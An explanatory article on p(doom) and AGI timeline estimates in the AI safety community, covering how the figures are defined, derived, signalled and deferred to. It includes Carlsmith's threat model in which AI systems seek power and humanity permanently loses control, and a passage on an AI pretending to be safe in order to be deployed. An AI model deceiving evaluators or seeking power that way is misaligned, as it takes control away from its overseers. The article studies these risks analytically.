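# P(doom) and AI timeline figures as social signals within the AI safety community

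## The two numbers and the people who exchange them

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach some named level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, exchange both numbers, and in the last few years journalists and politicians have started using them too.

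In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a p(doom) of 20%. His timeline is a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Most people give a single year when asked about their timeline.

### The community and its term

A fairly small group of people exchanges most of these figures. Many of them write on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users argue about how to do the most good with limited money and time. Others work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the AI Futures Project. MIRI warns that building superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, with current methods would be catastrophic, and the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts. Philanthropic funders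 such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pay for much of this work, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers. People often move between these organizations. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. He then ran a nonprofit, worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

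People in this community put probabilities on many things, so it isn't strange that they put one on the end of the world. In *The doom scale*, Levin describes a house party at a San Francisco commune whose ten residents all work in tech, where someone asked "So what's your p-doom?" shortly after the conversation started. The habit has critics within the community, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. In a complaint reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, and just as they seemed to listen, they invented p(doom) to trade instead.

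The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment of 25 May 2009. Tim Tyler, a programmer, was objecting to the gloom of a post called "This Failing Earth". He was writing about doomsday predictions in general, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). One of his guesses was that they wanted attention. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* says the phrase began as an inside joke among "rationalists", the community around LessWrong. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of catastrophe in public. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits Yudkowsky with popularising it. That may be partly right, since one LessWrong user told him that p(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of his essay "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in log-odds.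 Yudkowsky replied that the essay never tried to give an absolute number.

### From near zero to above 99%

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists figures from a dozen well-known people, ranging from 0% to 99.9%. The selection below adds some later figures and includes whatever each speaker attached to the number.

| Who | Figure | When | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity, "less likely than an asteroid" |
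| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | about 20% | July 2023 | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | October 2026 | doom if someone builds superintelligence |
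| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | on Grey and Segerie's list, September 2025 | the next 100 years |

These are prominent people who chose to give a number, so the table shows the range of their estimates but not how typical they are. Surveys are better evidence of what is typical. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

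People who become interested in AI because of its risks give much higher estimates. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the safety community, 59 attendees answered a similar question about the period before 2100, and their median was 25%. The audience at the Harvard event that *Views on AI Existential Risk* studied had a median of around 50% before the speakers began.

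### One number, several claims

No two entries in the last column of the table describe the same event. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people to drop the term partly for this reason. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence arrives. King estimated that there were about ten more readings. Some people even use the term for nuclear war and climate change.

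Start with the outcome. "Doom" may mean that everybody dies. It may also mean disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk takes in both, since it counts anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. How much this matters is easy to see from Alexander's own figures. His 20% is the chance that the first AIs beyond human power to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a further 30% chance that they, or the people controlling them, or some disaster on the way, permanently curtail human potential. Put together:

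0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44

Alexander's p(doom) is therefore 44% on Bostrom's definition, though he calls it 20%. Christiano's figure also depends on the definition. In April 2023 he gave about 20% for extinction and close to 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and newspapers reported the 50%.

The same slippage happens with survey results. Aaron Scher of MIRI, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), summarised the median view of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question with the 10% median also covered disempowerment, so a researcher who expects humanity to survive in a permanently diminished position could have contributed to that figure.

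A commenter under King's post made up a conversation to show how two people can misread each other's numbers. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. She means disempowerment, and isn't especially worried that AIs will kill everyone. Bob takes "doom" to mean killing everyone, and asks why AIs would do that. When Alice asks for his number, he says about 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Bob actually thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he considers it an acceptable consequence of the technology and leaves it out of his number. Alice comes away believing that he puts disempowerment at 5%.

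So Alice and Bob hardly disagree about what will happen, even though their numbers differ by 85 percentage points. They disagree about whether it would be acceptable for humanity to lose control of its future, which is hard to see from their numbers. Alice will probably collect evidence that AI systems are hard to control, which Bob already believes. Her usage is closer to Bostrom's and his is closer to plain English, but neither of them has said anything false. *Levels of Doom*, another LessWrong post, deals with the problem by splitting the question into extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a good future.

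P(doom) figures also cover different periods. Hubinger's covers ten years. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future, which could be far larger even if Fridman is no more worried about the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so a headline could use either of two ceilings that differ by a factor of ten.

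Finally, a figure may or may not assume that the dangerous technology arrives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *stop talking about p doom*, wanted to expand p(doom) into two parts, p(AGI) and p(doom | AGI), where the bar means "given that". If only AGI could bring doom about, then

p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom | AGI)

Two people can report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does will report 10%. So will someone who is sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If AGI arrived, the first person's p(doom) would double to 20%, while the second's would stay at 10%.

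People also drop conditions when they repeat these figures. On X, Irving gave his 50% on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence. SMARTmania, reporting on interviews with Irving and others, wrote that he compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and mentioned no condition. Forecasters also start from different assumptions. Some assume that companies will carry on as they are, while others factor in government intervention. Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that any such number should depend on what people do.

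The figures still carry some information. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree profoundly however "doom" is defined. But many of the quoted figures fall between 10% and 50%, and a gap within that range can come entirely from different definitions.

### Timelines, medians and modes

A timeline depends just as heavily on the definition of the milestone. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked some questions about machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median researcher gave even odds of this by 2047. Other questions asked about the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median dates for these two milestones, which many readers would take for the same thing, differed by more than 69 years. The AI Futures Project avoids some of this ambiguity by forecasting a narrower event,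 the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a 2026 update, one of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for that event from late 2029 to mid 2028.

"Median" matters in that sentence. A proper timeline is a spread of probability over many years, and there is more than one way to boil it down to a single date. Here is an invented forecaster's spread for the arrival of AGI:

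| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8% | 8% |
| 2029 | 12% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 30% |
| 2031 | 7% | 37% |
| 2032 | 5% | 42% |
| 2033 | 4% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 20% (2% a year) | 70% |
| after 2044, or never | 30% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2029. The median is the date with half the probability on each side, here the end of 2034. This forecaster could honestly give either as "my timeline". A listener who hears "2029" will probably think she expects AGI by then, although she sees an 80% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median comes later because delays can last decades, whereas AGI can't arrive much sooner than 2028 if it isn't here yet. Alexander's real numbers follow the same pattern. His median is 2034, and the scenario he considers most likely has AGI in 2031.

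### Signals

A signal is a statement or act from which listeners infer something about the speaker beyond its literal content. Suppose a guest at the San Francisco party answers "70%". The others can infer that the guest probably reads LessWrong and probably thinks AI companies should slow down. They learn less about AI, and only if they trust the guest's judgment. King considers the term a badge of the subculture. Harford lists making small talk, grabbing attention and building a reputation among the everyday uses of predictions, and says that a forecast doesn't have to come true even to build a reputation.

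Anyone can say "70%", including someone who privately believes 5%. A costly signal, meaning one that would be a bad deal for a person who didn't hold the belief, tells listeners more. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up stock options in a company expected to go public soon when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the way AI companies were behaving. He had been there only several months, so the options may have been worth less than a reader would assume. Giving them up is evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right.

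Bets are costly signals too, since a person who bets against their own beliefs should expect to lose money. One Effective Altruism Forum user has a public offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines (very capable AI arriving soon). Extinction is harder to bet on, because nobody who bet on it could collect their winnings. The risk of stating a high p(doom) also depends on the speaker. A party guest risks nothing, but an employee of an AI company may risk quite a lot.

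A p(doom) figure can be both a sincere belief and a signal, and Alexander is unusually frank about this. His p(doom) was 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a well-designed pause a 40% chance, which would naively lower his p(doom) to 12%. He doesn't lower it that far because he thinks pauses are likelier in worlds that would have turned out well anyway, and that a pause mostly postpones the danger. He thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it with a possible one, but he rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%. He also concedes that he may just be attached to a figure that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

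## How a personal estimate is produced

People mainly get these numbers by multiplying a chain of probabilities, extending a trend, or borrowing from someone they trust. The forecasters below are unusually open about how they reach their estimates, and even they mix these methods.

### Multiplying a chain of premises

Yoshua Bengio based his 20% estimate partly on two other probabilities. He saw a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate slightly.

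In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used a much longer chain to estimate the probability that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered only AI that could beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The AI also had to make and carry out plans, and to understand what it could gain from power over people. He wrote down six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

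| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
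| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The 65% is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, though he drew on other Open Philanthropy research and on expert opinion. He gave the third premise only 40% because training might remove most of the unwanted power-seeking, and ordinary testing would probably expose many of the systems that still had it. An AI could pretend to be safe to get deployed, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour and wasn't sure how common it would be. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. He gave the fifth a low probability because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina,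 is still far less severe than humans losing control.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. It would be hard to show that 40% is right for the third premise and 50% is wrong, so the calculation can't reliably distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% one. Carlsmith knew his estimate was this sensitive. When he used low and high guesses for each premise, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%.

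The 5% also accounts for a 35% chance that nobody can build this kind of AI by 2070. Someone who assumes it can be built by then, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, gets 8%.

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own figures. Their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half of them were at 2% or below. Here are five of the reviewers next to Carlsmith, with the columns numbered by premise:

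| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

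Aschenbrenner's total of 0.5% is a tenth of Carlsmith's 5%, yet they agree exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4, including on how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power. Aschenbrenner expected the technology later and thought people could correct its mistakes fairly easily. He also gave even odds that losing control would be a catastrophe, since the AIs' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. The totals alone don't show where the two agree or differ. Thorstad's estimate is even further from Carlsmith's, mostly because of premises 3 and 5.

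The best argument for writing out a chain of premises is probably that two people can find the premise they disagree about and argue about that, even if the total is unreliable. Carlsmith gave much the same reason for including numbers at all.

### Do long chains come out too low?

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his stated total is 65%. In a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because of the "multiple-stage fallacy". This is Yudkowsky's name for a set of mistakes that make an event look less likely as the number of steps grows.

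One influence on a personal estimate is the habit of giving middling probabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, worked out the effect in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain and gives a probability near 50% at each of *n* steps, the combined probability is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

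Another mistake is harder to spot. Each probability in a chain should assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and people don't adjust enough for that. Take an invented case in which AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and nobody knows which, so each possibility gets 50%. A disaster takes three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it's easy. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and three of those multiply to 12.5%. But the right answer is

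(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.365

or 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. After two steps, the chance of the third is 89%. A forecaster who writes down 50% three times gets about a third of the correct figure.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's own example, the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver split Trump's path into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that at each later stage Silver was still picturing the Trump he had started with, instead of a candidate who had just surprised everybody several times. Such a mistake is easy to make because imagined events rarely feel as surprising as real ones.

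People also forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepted that this made the product of his probabilities a lower bound, but he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

Soares tried the experiment on himself. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises, and on those Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed off the cuff at all six and got 69%. So his estimate fell by eight points when he split the same question into more pieces. (He thought both answers were too low.)

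Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected to the result more than to the arithmetic. In the comments under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one. He argued that if a catastrophe is coming, a careful study shouldn't leave people that confident that it isn't. He also recognised the obvious reply that some claims are unlikely because they need many separate things to be true. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, it's reasonable to be confident that the next one won't be magenta.

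Carlsmith's reply was along these lines. Some predictions really do have many parts, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to split that up would only hide how unlikely it is. The skill is in finding the number of separate claims that an argument actually contains, and he thought his had at least two or three. His three-premise version comes to almost the same total as the long one:

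0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05

This support is weaker than it looks, because Carlsmith admitted he had got used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also conceded to Soares that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to do much worse, so 40% was perhaps too low for the fifth premise.

Kaufman had defended such chains of probabilities years earlier. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the odds that people frozen after death will one day live again through cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had succeeded. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A forecaster in the thread under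 Carlsmith's draft made a similar case from geopolitics, arguing that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that going through the steps brings their estimates back down.

Listing many routes to an outcome can also bias an estimate upwards. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reverse form of the fallacy, in which someone gives each route a modest probability. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them happens. Soares made a related point by applying a chain of conditions to survival instead of doom. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance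 of survival. Carlsmith wasn't convinced that survival needs all three, but the example shows how much an estimate depends on whether the chain of conditions leads to survival or to doom.

The downward bias is probably real. Garfinkel's premises multiply to 0.4%, and he was surprised, because he would have guessed something closer to a couple of percent. Something similar happened when 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, went through the same premises. Their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole chain was 1%. (Multiplying medians is a rough check, since no individual forecaster need hold all of them.)

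Still, the bias can't explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's estimate fell eight points when he doubled the number of steps, but the two were 72 points apart. Most of that gap comes from their different views about AI. On the same three premises, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, while Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%.

### Extending a trend

Estimating a date can be more like ordinary forecasting. A forecaster can find a quantity that has been growing steadily and work out when it will reach some important level. The most detailed public attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It relies mainly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that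 it completes 80% of the time.

The simplest version of the forecast needs three inputs. They are the present time horizon, the time it takes to double, and the time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's programmers. Then

months to go = doubling time × log₂(time horizon needed ÷ present time horizon)

where log₂ gives the number of doublings. Suppose, to have a round number, that AI can now do one-hour tasks. If an Automated Coder has to manage tasks that take a person three years, or about 6,000 working hours, that leaves 12.6 doublings. At 5.5 months each, they take 69 months. If the doubling time is really four months, the wait drops to 50 months. If one-year tasks are enough, it drops again to 44.

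The AI Futures Model complicates this in several ways. Companies may not be able to keep increasing their computing power and staff at the present rate, which would slow the trend. AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. Each doubling of the time horizon may also take less time than the one before. The project expects this because it thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would require the time horizon to become infinite at some date. If one doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months.

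These inputs have no agreed values, so each forecaster gives a range for each one. A computer then runs the model many times with different values from those ranges, and each run produces a date. Together, the dates form the forecaster's probability distribution over years.

The model then continues past coding to superintelligence. Once AI writes all the code, progress depends more on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. If AI gets better at this quickly enough, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In Lifland's median case, research taste alone isn't enough for that, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his runs, the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model less than the coding part.

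### Measurement and judgement

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026, three months after the model came out, shows both kinds side by side.

| Input | Basis | Change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing AI systems | METR's measurements | A new version of METR's tests, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
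| Present doubling time | METR's measurements, plus judgement about which part of the trend to trust | From 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgement | From three years to one (Kokotajlo) |
| Whether doublings speed up | Mostly theoretical judgement | None listed |

Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. They moved partly because new AI systems had kept up the fast growth that began in 2024. But Kokotajlo also divided his requirement for full automation by three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling. By the simple formula, this judgement accounts for about a third of his move. In the full model its share was probably smaller, because the last doublings go faster.

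That input could have changed much more. When the model came out, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month time horizon would be enough or whether AI might need a 100-year one. Those are about ten doublings apart, or well over three years of progress at the April rate.

Forecasters also adjust the model's output. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's inputs, and he moved this to mid 2032 because he was worried about undiscovered mistakes and about AI companies running short of training data, which the model leaves out. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the project's previous model and was glad he had. Kokotajlo had the opposite instinct and felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He had learned to trust such feelings to some extent but also wanted to be cautious, so he kept the model's median and widened the spread on both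 sides. He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines.

The design of the model is also a judgement, perhaps the biggest one. The previous version came out in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, the project's scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the April version had, more because of improvements to the modelling than because of new evidence. For example, the April version's builders had unknowingly assumed that software research doesn't get harder as the easy ideas run out.

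### New inputs in August 2026

By the summer the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of estimating the date in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

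They also give a simplified version of the uplift forecast with only three inputs. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an Automated Coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028.

The figure of 2x is a compromise between sources that differ widely. A METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, but people may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. With 4x in the formula, the Automated Coder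 arrives in autumn 2027, and with 1.2x it arrives in spring 2029.

Kokotajlo arrived at his doubling time in a similar way. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies doubling about every two months. He and his co-authors lengthened this to around 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was unusually strong for its date. If employees exaggerate by the same factor in every survey, the growth is still very fast. But Kokotajlo settled on five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

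Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and adjusted the result. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The three methods had given quite similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only limited support for the dates, because all three methods feed into the same model of growth in computing power and research. The project updated again in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses.

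### Borrowing from other people

Kokotajlo's five months is a small example of deference, which means moving towards someone else's estimate because of who holds it, without checking their reasons. Deference can also change a person's p(doom) enormously.

At a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave two numbers. His independent impression, meaning what he would believe from his own reasoning alone, was over 50%. His all-things-considered view, after giving weight to what other people think, was 10–20%. To see how one can turn into the other, suppose that Hinton's own figure is 50% and everyone else's is 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. A plain average that gives his own view 22% of the weight comes to

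(0.22 × 50%) + (0.78 × 5%) ≈ 15%

Those weights are invented, and Hinton may not have done such a mechanical calculation. But both of his numbers are legitimate answers to "what's your p(doom)?", even though one is about three times the other.

It is hard to decide how far to defer to other people's estimates. When the superforecasters put the figure at 1%, Carlsmith moved towards them somewhat, but not much. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on questions this far ahead was unproven, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he also saw that ignoring them would be inconsistent, because if a high figure from them would have made him more confident, a low one had to make him at least a little less confident.

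A person can even base the whole estimate on deference. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested an argument with just two steps. The first is the probability of AGI by 2070. The second is the probability that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right to consider doom likely if that happens. Someone could fill this in without knowing anything about AI, just by judging the people. This can be reasonable, since most people handle medical advice the same way. But the resulting estimate contains no new evidence about AI, and anyone who treats it as a separate opinion will be misled.

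### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose three people, A, B and C, all start with a p(doom) of 10%. In odds, that is 1 to 9, or one chance of doom for every nine chances of no doom. A finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if doom is coming as if it isn't. This triples the odds to 3 to 9, so A now says 25%.

B hasn't seen the evidence but trusts A's judgement completely, so B also says 25%. There is nothing wrong with that, and 25% may be what B ought to believe.

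C then hears that two sensible people have both gone from 10% to 25%. C assumes that each of them found something separately, and multiplies the odds by three twice:

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 3 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are 50%, so C has reached a 50% chance of doom from a single piece of evidence that justifies only 25%. If another friend had also copied A, C would have multiplied by three again and reached 75%. This can happen without anyone lying or exaggerating if B gives a number without saying where it came from.

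Stating both kinds of number fixes this. If B says "10% on my own, 25% now that I've talked to A", C can see that B has added nothing and will stop at 25%. Without both numbers, people can also make the opposite error. Someone who reads that Hinton's p(doom) is 10–20% and lowers it because many other experts are less worried has counted those experts twice, since Hinton had already lowered his figure because of them.

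It is hard to know how often this happens, but the conditions for it exist. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, and that they were a heavily selected group. In one documented case, the August timelines, Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's private estimate when choosing his starting uplift and deferred partly to Greenblatt and Lifland on the doubling time. Anyone who averages the timelines of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three independent forecasts will therefore count some of Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions twice.

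## How well grounded the estimates are

Carlsmith's chain of premises shows where his 5% comes from, but readers still have to decide whether to believe the probability he assigns to each premise. The best-known argument for believing none of these probabilities is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They reissued the essay in 2026 because p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever and, in their view, the estimates had become no more rigorous.

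### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. We can't learn much from these about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, points out that even unusual events resemble others in some ways. No country had left the euro when Greece nearly did in 2015, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but say that extinction caused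 by AI is much less similar to any past event than a Greek exit was.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts nobody has seen. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less well supported, and it has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

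The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement, supported by a record of being right before. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because that record is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same applies to forecasts of human extinction from AI.

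Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a statistical problem, which can be illustrated with two hypothetical forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two forecast separate sets of events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors. If F and G answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives around 100,000, which is still far more than anyone answers. A good record on everyday questions therefore can't show whether a forecaster's 1% should have been one in a million.

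They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both seem plausible. Their point about scoring is less convincing. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so it's safer to answer near the top of one's range. But consider someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million:

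(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 0.0001%) ≈ 0.5%

This is near the top of the range, and it's also simply the right answer for someone that unsure.

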